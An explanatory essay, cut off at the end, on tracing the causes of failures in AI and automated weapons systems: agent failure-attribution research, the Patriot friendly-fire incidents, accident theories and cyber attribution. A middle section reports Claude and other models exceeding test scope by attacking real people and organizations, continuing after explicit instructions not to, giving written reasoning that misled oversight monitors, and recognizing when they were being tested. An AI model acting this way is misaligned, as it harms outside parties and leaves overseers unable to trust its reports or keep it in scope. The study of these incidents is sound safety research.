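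An image classifier will normally give the same label to the same image if the software and settings stay the same. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun may differ from the original by chance. Investigators therefore have to run each version many times and compare how often it fails. This takes a lot of computation when a failure involves hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to build software that finds the step responsible.

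### Automating the search for the wrong step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. Each log covered a failed attempt to answer a practical question, often by searching the web. For every failure, the researchers wanted to know which agent made the decisive error and at which step. They defined an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, provided that later steps adjusted to the correction.

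Three experts labelled 184 failures, which took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. Before they discussed their labels, each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own. The researchers then tested three ways for a language model to find the error. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the log in half and chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake.

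The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for finding the step. On logs from a more elaborate, hand-designed system, the best accuracy for finding the step was 8.77 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. These results date from May 2025 and are a poor guide to what software can do today, because the strongest reasoning models the researchers name, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are now well behind the frontier.

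The experts' uncertainty is harder to dismiss because it comes partly from the question itself. When any of several corrections might have rescued a task, Zhang and colleagues count only the earliest. This gives researchers one answer to score, but it would be a bad rule for an inquiry. At Kenwood, it would select the detector's false alarm and ignore the principal's failure to notice the cancellation, which is probably easier to prevent.

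More recent work has put automated attribution into daily use. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. When an inspection confirms a failure, another company's AI model helps decide whether the cause was the agent's own model or its instructions, tools or surrounding software. Staff repair faults in the instructions, tools and software. The system turns model errors into training examples, each cut off at the first wrong decision and paired with a correction.

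Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases at inspection fell from 6.42 to 1.97 percent. This is good evidence that the whole process works, but it does not measure how often the attribution is right, since training could help even if the system assigned some failures to the wrong component. A food-delivery company also gets a steady supply of failures and can see whether a repair reduced them, while investigators of a wrongful strike may have only one failure to study.

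### Anthropic's two explanations

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had entered the systems of real outside organizations during security tests. The test instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. On this account, the models acted on false information from the test instructions.

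In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its new assessment covered four incidents, three of them in depth. It still believed that none would have happened if the test systems had been isolated as planned, so the misconfiguration remained a cause. But the company now also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

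The researchers used controlled replay to separate the two causes. If a model had acted only because the test had misled it, better information should have stopped it. They restarted Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record of one of its runs and edited the evidence it saw. At one point, they made the signs of a real system stronger. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent.

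When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. A false belief therefore explains some of the behaviour, though not why the model carried on when it had strong evidence but no outright statement.

Mythos 5 could recognize real systems, but something about the long task kept it from using that ability. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, about 1 percent of the model's actions included a clear statement that a system was real.

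Part of the explanation may be momentum, the model's tendency to continue what it has already started. When the researchers added a reminder of which systems were in scope immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. It stopped 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns separated the reminder from that step, and never without a reminder. The reruns cannot measure this effect cleanly because they start partway through a record in which the model has often already begun to misbehave.

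Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized this. Similar misconfigurations exposed different weaknesses, and investigators who looked only at the open connection would have missed this difference.

The July account had also cited one event as somewhat reassuring. An unreleased research model had stopped on its own after recognizing that it was inside a real company's system. In September the researchers repeatedly restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If every further ten actions had an independent 5.5 percent chance of including a stop, the model would probably have stopped within about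 130 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

Anthropic's July mistake came largely from relying on the models' written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works towards an action. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the company took this to be what the model believed. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Written reasoning can leave out what drove an action, and it can mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake.

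White-box tools helped only a little. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated, the researchers' software translated an internal signal as "this is real". That software can produce plausible but false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own. The company says it still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That trust is hard to reconcile with what went wrong in July. Reruns have their own problems, but they measure what the model does when the evidence changes, without relying on its account of itself.

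Anthropic had full access to its own records and still missed some of the evidence at first. Its July search covered about 141,000 records of test runs but overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident turned up there in August. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

### The same model in a different test

All four incidents came from tests that one outside partner had built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that this was a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. That conclusion explains reasonably well how the connection came to be open, but a separate incident shows that it explains the models' behaviour poorly.

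The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5 in July with internet access that the institute had deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The behaviour can therefore occur without a misconfiguration that accidentally connects the model to the internet.

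The institute's tests also roughly approximate the swap in which investigators change only the model. UK AISI found out-of-scope actions in 1 of 35 runs (about 3 percent) with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5. This suggests that the choice of model mattered, though the comparison is weaker because it is unclear whether both models faced the same mix of tasks.

The institute then ran its own replay. A model working on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited such a summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person Mythos 5 was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. When asked directly about the situation, the model usually answered after about four edits that continuing would harm a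 real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue instead of asking, it kept attacking in every rerun, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

This result is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because it separates what the model could say about the situation from what it did. Anyone who had only questioned the model would have heard correct answers and wrongly predicted its behaviour from them. The reruns also support the warning about written reasoning. Across the models that carried on, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

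Replay is also less reliable with capable models, which may detect that the situation is simulated. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it did so too often for them to trust the results. Image classifiers do not pose this problem for investigators, but a language model that helps choose targets may well.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked detailed information about the training. Anthropic, which has that information, did not find a single root cause either, but it found that adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the original incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer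 models.

A fault can sometimes be fixed without being located. Keeta's engineers trace a failure to a decision and train on the correction without finding which weights produced it, and Anthropic seems to have reduced a bad tendency without knowing where it came from. But not knowing the cause makes it harder to tell whether a repair is real. Anthropic's two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. A still newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack at all in the institute's reruns, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

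## The view that the organization and the design are the cause

People who hold this view look for the cause in an organization's decisions about buying, testing and using a system. They expect operators to make mistakes and parts to have faults, and they want to know why an ordinary mistake or fault was enough to kill someone. If controlled replay showed that a classifier mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher because a weak radio link had degraded the picture, they would still ask why the army bought that link, why nobody tested the classifier on degraded pictures, and why the analyst had so little time.

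People who hold this view argue mainly that the same accident can happen again with different people. The theories behind the view come mostly from studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and chemical plants, and each theory leads investigators to look for different evidence.

### How the theories answer one another

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two properties it depends on. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly changes others, leaving little time to step in. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will have accidents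 that nobody can foresee or prevent. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature to the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

An investigator following Perrow would find out which parts shared power, data or a communication link, how long people had to react, and whether anyone had seen the same combination of events before. The last point matters most because if engineers already knew about the problem, the accident was not the unforeseeable kind Perrow described.

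Other researchers replied that some organizations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They studied two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams, and called them *high-reliability organizations*. They attributed the low number of accidents to a shared commitment to safety, authority that can pass to people at the scene, learning from near misses, and a lot of redundancy. Investigators who follow this theory look at training records, near-miss reports, and evidence of whether a junior person could stop the process.

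Dulac and colleagues think this reply misses Perrow's point. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. Researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather, which is a serious weakness in applying the theory to a weapon in combat. But Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's pessimism, because engineers can simplify a system instead of adding more safeguards.

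In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each defence between a hazard and a loss is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people at the controls, and others are weaknesses that designers and managers created long before the accident. Investigators therefore list every defence that should have stopped the accident and find out when and why each one failed. The American military's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) builds on Reason's work. It sorts contributing factors into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision, and organizational influences.

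Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Reason's Swiss cheese model treats failure as random. This is a little unfair to Reason, who attributes the long-standing weaknesses in a system to decisions. But the model's separate slices are still misleading, because one decision can open holes in several defences at once.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered an explanation of how the holes get there. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Under both pressures, behaviour will "very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance", according to a caption reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021). Each shortcut seems safe because the last one was. To detect this drift, investigators need to compare what people were doing on the day of the failure with records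 from several years, such as old procedures, staffing levels and training schedules. A computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift. It was built from Rasmussen's own ideas, so it shows that those ideas are consistent, but not that armies behave this way.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, she describes a system as a set of controllers, some human and some software, each acting on an internal model of the state of whatever it controls. Feedback keeps that model up to date. If the feedback is missing, late or wrong, a controller can do something dangerous even when every part works as specified. At Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, which exploded in 2014, the protection devices worked as designed. Designers and operators believed that the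 liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. This had been true of an earlier catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had changed and nobody had repeated the test.

Investigators who use Leveson's method ask what each controller was responsible for, what orders it could give, what model of the situation it used and what feedback it received. These questions are more useful than Perrow's two properties because the answers usually suggest something to fix.

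### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system built by Raytheon. Its computer tracks objects by radar, classifies them by flight path and other features, and shows the results to the crew as symbols. Programmers wrote its classification rules, so it was not a trained model, but its crews had much the same problem as people who rely on trained models. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

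Early on 23 March local time (22 March in official reports, which use Greenwich time), two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

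Patriot's rules for recognizing anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The British inquiry thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

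The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly by answering the battery's coded query. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code, Mode 4, was working but got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's computer.

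The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a wider picture of who was flying where. The inquiry thought the missing equipment might also explain why they did not have the Mode 1 codes.

Two days later, according to Ding's *Machine Failing*, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. Pilots already disliked flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

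About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Ding links this loss to "ghost tracks", false missile paths that could appear when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a Patriot battery, described the problem in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), saying that some of the missiles on the screen did not exist and others were American aircraft.

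Ding counts these incidents as three of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, or 25 percent. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts two of 11 by American units, or 18 percent. The difference seems to be the F-16, which Patriot tracked but did not shoot at, so Hawley's figure is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target. The other nine engagements were against real missiles.

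The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found three general shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot also ran largely automatically. This suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

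That ratio affects what share of the software's warnings are false. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third would be wrong. In a war with 900 missiles and 4,100 flights, well under 1 percent of its warnings would be false. Software with no fault in its code could therefore be a sensible choice for the second war but dangerous in the first.

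John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied how Patriot crews had come to trust the machine so much. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, had asked for the study because he worried about operators' "lack of vigilance". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. They traced the problem to what they call "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated what they could and left the rest to crews without checking whether people could do it.

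Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix this, and operator training did not include the warnings. Apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made users more confident. The Army drilled crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key posts. As the software took over more tasks, operators began supervising the machine, but their training did not change. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) fits this account. It found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft, which is a good example of Rasmussen's drift.

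Hawley's explanation is persuasive but deliberately broad, because Vane had asked how the branch got into this position rather than for another reconstruction of each shot. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. The same culture of quick reactions and trust also contributed to the nine engagements of real missiles, so changing it might have had drawbacks.

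### Leveson's method applied to the Tornado

Leveson's method for investigating accidents is called *Causal Analysis based on System Theory* (CAST). McCarthy (2013) applied it to the Tornado in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised.

McCarthy began with the hazard, which had three conditions: a friendly aircraft was within range, the battery did not recognize it as friendly, and the battery fired. Commanders could not remove the first condition, because jets and missile batteries had to operate in the same area. They could only require safeguards, such as a second way to identify aircraft and coordination between air and ground forces.

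McCarthy next drew the control structure. A combined headquarters in Qatar directed separate air and land commands. Below them, an RAF air wing controlled the Tornado and a Patriot battalion controlled the battery. After setting out the events and the physical failures, McCarthy examined the levels from the bottom up.

| Controller | Responsibility | Mistaken belief | Missing feedback or information |
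|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | Identify the aircraft as friendly | The transponder was working | No cockpit warning, and nobody reported the missing replies |
| Patriot crew | Identify targets and decide whether to fire | A missile was attacking them, and Mode 4 would reveal any friendly aircraft | Mode 1 codes and the wider air picture |
| Patriot battalion | Give batteries codes, threat information and training | Possibly that a battery on its own could still recognize friendly aircraft | No data link to the battery |
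| RAF air wing | Send out aircraft that could identify themselves | A ground check of Mode 4 was enough | No reported result from a check in flight |
| Land and air commands | Coordinate aircraft and missile batteries | None identified | Approach routes ignored the batteries' positions |
| Combined headquarters | Set policy for both | Ground checks kept transponders working | No requirement to check them during missions |

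Both crews held reasonable but false beliefs, and each lacked information that could have corrected them. The Tornado crew had a procedure for flying with a broken transponder, but they could use it only if they knew the transponder was broken. An investigator who stopped at "transponder failure" or "the crew fired too soon" would miss that both crews lacked this information.

McCarthy then looked at coordination. Liaison officers worked in both the air and land commands, yet the published approach to the air base took no account of where the Patriots were. The step on change over time is weaker, because its examples of migration towards higher risk, the broken transponder and the missing data link, look more like sudden problems than gradual drift. The decline in operators' skills would have been a better example.

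McCarthy recommended cockpit warnings for every kind of transponder failure, independent checks of the codes before take-off, and further checks as aircraft passed between controllers. McCarthy also recommended that approach routes take nearby batteries into account, that commanders reconsider letting a battery operate alone, and that batteries narrow their missile criteria to local threats, using voice instructions if the data link was down. Finally, McCarthy wanted crews to learn to override the computer's classification. This training would help only crews with time and some independent information, and this crew had little of either.

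The analysis is less certain at the higher levels of the control structure. McCarthy worked mainly from published summaries, which did not explain why the two commands failed to coordinate. McCarthy also makes clear that the entry for what the battalion believed is a guess. Officers could have answered these questions in interviews, so an official investigator using CAST should start interviewing early.

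### Decisions made in procurement

McCarthy's chart covers only the forces in the Gulf. It omits Raytheon and the Army's procurement officials, although Leveson's own model includes developers. Ding thinks developers and procurement officials made the most important decisions.

Ding criticizes the *waterfall* model of software development, in which contractors fix the requirements, then design, write and test the software in sequence. Soldiers first try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing displays, leaves some hazards undiscovered, and prevents developers from fixing known ones. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot control panel, which the Army had already paid for and put into service, was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

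Ding's clearest example is probably the 1991 Patriot failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where a Scud missile killed 28 Americans in a barracks. The Patriot computer had run for so long that its timing had become inaccurate. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

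Ding compares this theory with normal accidents and high reliability, and considers what evidence would favour each.

| | Software development | High reliability | Normal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main actors | Contractors and procurement officials | The military unit using the system | The military unit using the system |
| When the main decisions happen | Years or decades earlier | After the system enters service | During both design and use |
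| How software contributes | Developers did not use operators' feedback | Operators lacked the training to manage it | It made the system complex and tightly coupled |
| Evidence in its favour | A known flaw from development that training could not have fixed | Mistakes that a better-prepared unit would have contained | A new and unexpected interaction |
| Closest Patriot evidence | Identification problems known from exercises | Inexperienced crews and routine drills | Ghost tracks before the F/A-18 loss |

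The theories can all be partly right. Ding's stronger claim is that even experienced Patriot crews could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. The Tornado evidence does not fully support this. The British inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, and McCarthy notes that the crew could have entered narrower missile criteria if the battalion had told them to. Commanders in Kuwait could therefore have made the crew's job safer, even though procurement had made it harder.

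It is also hard to show that waterfall development makes accidents more likely, because Ding's accident cases all come from systems built that way. The one contrasting case is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works closely with users. Its planning tool had problems during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which involved 2,627 flights, and engineers made several fixes within 12 hours. This evidence is encouraging but limited, as Ding acknowledges. It comes from one operation, and the tool scheduled flights rather than choosing targets.

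### Responsibility, stopping points and agreement

The most common complaint about this view is that nobody ends up responsible. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). McCarthy's thesis goes further and calls blame "the enemy of safety". These statements may sound like excuses to the families of the dead.

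But a control structure can make responsibility clearer, because it lists who had the authority to send the Mode 1 codes, narrow the missile criteria or move the approach route. The method does not require an inquiry to leave out the names of the people in those posts, so an inquiry that does this has chosen to. Investigators can record who held each responsibility and leave punishment to someone else.

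It is hard to know where to stop tracing causes. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* summarizes Leveson's criticism that in older methods the analyst's stopping point is a choice, "and usually a convenient one". The criticism applies to CAST too. McCarthy stopped at the headquarters in Qatar, Ding went back to a 1985 contract, and another analyst could go back further to the Cold War planners who wanted Patriot.

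Almost any accident can be traced to a tight budget, so investigators need a rule for when to stop looking for earlier causes. A reasonable rule is to continue as long as they can name a decision, someone who could have made it differently with the information available then, and a likely effect on the accident. The missing Mode 1 codes clearly meet these conditions. A general preference for waterfall development meets them only if investigators can connect it to a particular flaw, such as the unfixed misclassification problem.

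Analysts also tend to find the kinds of causes their method is designed to detect. American and British investigators shared evidence about the Tornado openly, but each country emphasized problems in the other's equipment or procedures. The American announcement, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed Patriot's misidentification of the aircraft to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. Five of the eight factors on the British list have "Patriot" in their names. This contrast may exaggerate the disagreement, because a press release is shorter than an inquiry summary.

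Leveson describes a more controlled comparison, published by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, in which two expert teams examined the design of the same fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, one team used HAZOP, a standard technique that looks for deviations from normal operation. After the plant had a fire, the other team, which did not know about it, used STPA, Leveson's method for predicting hazards. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. The HAZOP team proposed 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that had contributed to the fire. Because only one team used each method, any difference in results could be due to the teams rather than the methods. The study also tested how well the methods predict hazards, not how well they explain an accident that has already happened.

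A single fact can fit several HFACS levels, even though the shared categories are supposed to make analysts more consistent. A Patriot crew without Mode 1 codes may have committed an unsafe act by not finding them, worked under poor conditions because the data link was missing, and suffered from poor supervision because the battalion allowed the situation. McCarthy's CAST analysis mentions the missing codes under the battery, the battalion and the combined headquarters, so anyone who counted entries to see which level was most at fault would count the same problem three times.

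Agreement rates can also be misleading. Suppose two analysts use HFACS to code the same 100 accidents, and each finds poor supervision in 90 of them. If each had picked those 90 at random, they would still agree on about 82 accidents, so agreeing on 84 would be only slightly better than chance. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. In this example kappa is 2 divided by 18, or 0.11, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. An inquiry that relies on HFACS categories should have a second analyst code the evidence independently and publish the kappa.

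### Applying the view to AI

Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to current AI. They complain that developers concentrate on the model, through benchmarks, alignment training and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and neglect the organization around it. One of their examples is a health-care model that helped decide which patients got extra care. Its developers used past spending as a stand-in for how ill people were. American health care spends less on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The model had learned the target its developers gave it, and although they had worried about bias, they did not see that this target would cause it.

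A forensic investigator who tested only whether that model predicted spending correctly might find nothing wrong. An investigator using Leveson's questions would ask who chose spending as the target, what they believed it measured, and whether they received information about patients' health. The same questions apply to a targeting system whose developers train it to match analysts' past decisions, including the mistaken ones.

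Kroll and colleagues also argue that improving only the model can shift responsibility onto front-line developers and users. The warning is fair, but their emphasis on organizations can go too far. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 went out of scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the institute's arrangements are unlikely to explain all the difference. Kroll and colleagues' examples also come mainly from famous disasters. Many organizations with rushed staff and poor communication never have a disaster, so finding these problems after an accident does not prove that they caused it.

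Trained models make one part of CAST harder: finding out what criteria the system used. Investigators could learn that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because people had written those criteria down. A trained classifier has no written criteria, so investigators would have to change its inputs and run it again to find out what it classifies as a missile. They would need the forensic methods as well as the interviews and organization charts.

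## The view that an attack must be ruled out first

Suppose investigators change a classifier's inputs one at a time and discover that it labels any lorry with a white cross on its roof as a rocket launcher. They now know which feature the model responds to, but not how it learned to do so. The training images may have included several launchers with crosses by chance, or an enemy may have put them there. The army needs better images in either case, but if an enemy was responsible, it also has an intruder who may still be able to reach its other data.

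Security specialists consider the possibility of an attack from the start because an attacker gains a lot when sabotage looks like an accident. The victim repairs the wrong part, keeps using a compromised system and has nobody to retaliate against. Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, worked this way. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe how it strained the machines so that they broke down over months or years. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, adds that it hid what was happening from the operators. An engineer who examined a broken centrifuge might well have found only a worn part.

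This view is more about what to check first than about what is probable. Someone can believe that 99 failures in 100 are accidents and still check for an attack first, because the attack may be continuing and its traces, such as a radio signal, may soon be gone. The weakness of this view is that a contractor with a faulty model, or a commander who ignored a warning, would much rather blame a foreign hacker. Investigators therefore need a way to test whether there was an attack, and the study of cyberattacks provides most of what they need.

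### Machine, person and sponsor

When people ask who was behind a computer attack, they may be asking different things. Clark and Landau, in *Untangling Attribution*, distinguish the owner of the machine, its location and the person who used it. Which of these matters depends on what the investigator wants to do. To stop a flood of traffic from overwhelming a website, a network operator must quickly find the addresses of enough of the attacking machines, and can accept blocking a few innocent ones. A prosecutor has more time but needs to identify a person and present evidence that will persuade a jury.

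The hardest attacks to trace pass through several computers. An intruder breaks into one machine, uses it to break into another, and attacks the real target from there. The owners of the machines in between are victims too. Tracing the attack requires records from each machine, often under a different country's laws, and some attackers may choose countries where the police are unlikely to help. Clark and Landau conclude that attaching a personal identity to all internet traffic would not solve this, because the intruder would be using somebody else's computer.

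Lin distinguishes the person at the keyboard from the party ultimately responsible, and illustrates the difference with a hypothetical attack. George, a hacker in Greece, breaks into a US military computer in San Francisco through the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, whose boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence. The friend complained about the San Francisco facility, but neither mentioned hacking. One could argue that Greece, China, the crime group or Russia is responsible. Technical evidence could lead investigators to the computer in Greece, and other clues to George, but deciding which of the four is responsible also takes a judgement about law and policy.

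The same separation applies when someone feeds a drone false satellite-navigation signals. Direction-finding equipment may locate the transmitter, but the location does not identify the crew or show whether their government ordered the transmission, a local commander acted without orders, or the crew were trying to mislead a different aircraft.

Rid and Buchanan's Q Model organizes the work by type of question. Tactical questions are about how the attack worked. Operational questions are about its overall design and what sort of attacker could have carried it out. Strategic questions are about who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually increases from the tactical questions to the strategic ones because, as they put it, "exploit code rarely reveals motivation". They caution against using the model as a checklist, since analysts sometimes find a political clue first, and technicians then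 go back to look for something they missed.

The operational question is probably the most useful one for AI, because it concerns what an attacker would have needed. Stuxnet's designers needed detailed information about Iran's centrifuges and somewhere to test the malware, which left only a few governments as suspects. Planting a hidden trigger in a classified targeting model would also take unusual access, either to the training data or to the model itself. Jamming a drone takes a transmitter within range. If nobody outside the developer could have reached the training data, investigators should look for an insider or give up the poisoning theory.

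Investigators usually answer the strategic question with evidence from outside the computer. In 1998 American investigators discovered that spies had been copying files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. They eventually attributed the campaign, known as Moonlight Maze, to the Russian government with the help of intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead pictures of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment.

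Investigators also cannot infer what an attacker intended from the damage alone. Rid and Buchanan point out that a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or a mistake by an intruder who was only looking around. Similarly, a spoofed signal that sends a drone into a school may come from someone who only meant to make it miss a barracks.

### Rival explanations and confidence levels

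Analysts tend to find what their organization expects. Rid and Buchanan imagine, for example, Saudi investigators who trace an attack on the national oil company to a few local Shia activists. Officials who already distrust the Shia minority might decide that Iran gave the orders, even if the evidence did not fully support that conclusion. An army at war is at least as prone to blame its enemy. The remedy is to write down several explanations, test each against the evidence and, in serious cases, have a separate "red team" repeat the whole investigation.

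The most useful evidence is whatever one explanation predicts and its rivals do not. Lin gives the example of the Cheonan, a South Korean warship that sank in March 2010. An international team recovered a torpedo's propulsion parts from the site, and an accident on board would not explain their presence. The parts matched drawings that North Korea had given to foreign buyers, and a number in Korean script matched the marking on a North Korean torpedo that investigators already had. A few small submarines had left a North Korean base two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it, while neighbouring countries' submarines were at or near their bases. The marking is the weakest evidence because anyone can paint a number on a torpedo, but faking all of the evidence together would have been much harder.

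Investigators also have to report how good their evidence is. American intelligence agencies use three confidence levels, which Lin sets out:

| Confidence | What it generally means |
|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, or the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement may still be wrong |
| Moderate | The information is plausible and from credible sources, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence |
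| Low | The information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or there are serious concerns about the sources |

These levels describe how well the evidence supports a judgement, not how probable an attack is. An inquiry could judge with high confidence that an attack was unlikely if complete logs showed nothing suspicious, but only with low confidence if most of the logs were missing. Reporting only "an attack is unlikely" would hide this difference.

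The confidence needed in a finding depends on what someone wants to do with it. An army might reasonably change its passwords on a weak suspicion, but it should want much better evidence before firing a missile in response.

It also helps if investigators publish the alternative explanation they could not exclude. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant concluded with high confidence that a group of hackers belonged to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. It acknowledged that the hackers could instead be some other secret, well-funded organization of Chinese speakers that had spent years doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. Stating this alternative strengthened Mandiant's case, because readers could see how implausible it was.

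### The planted evidence in Olympic Destroyer

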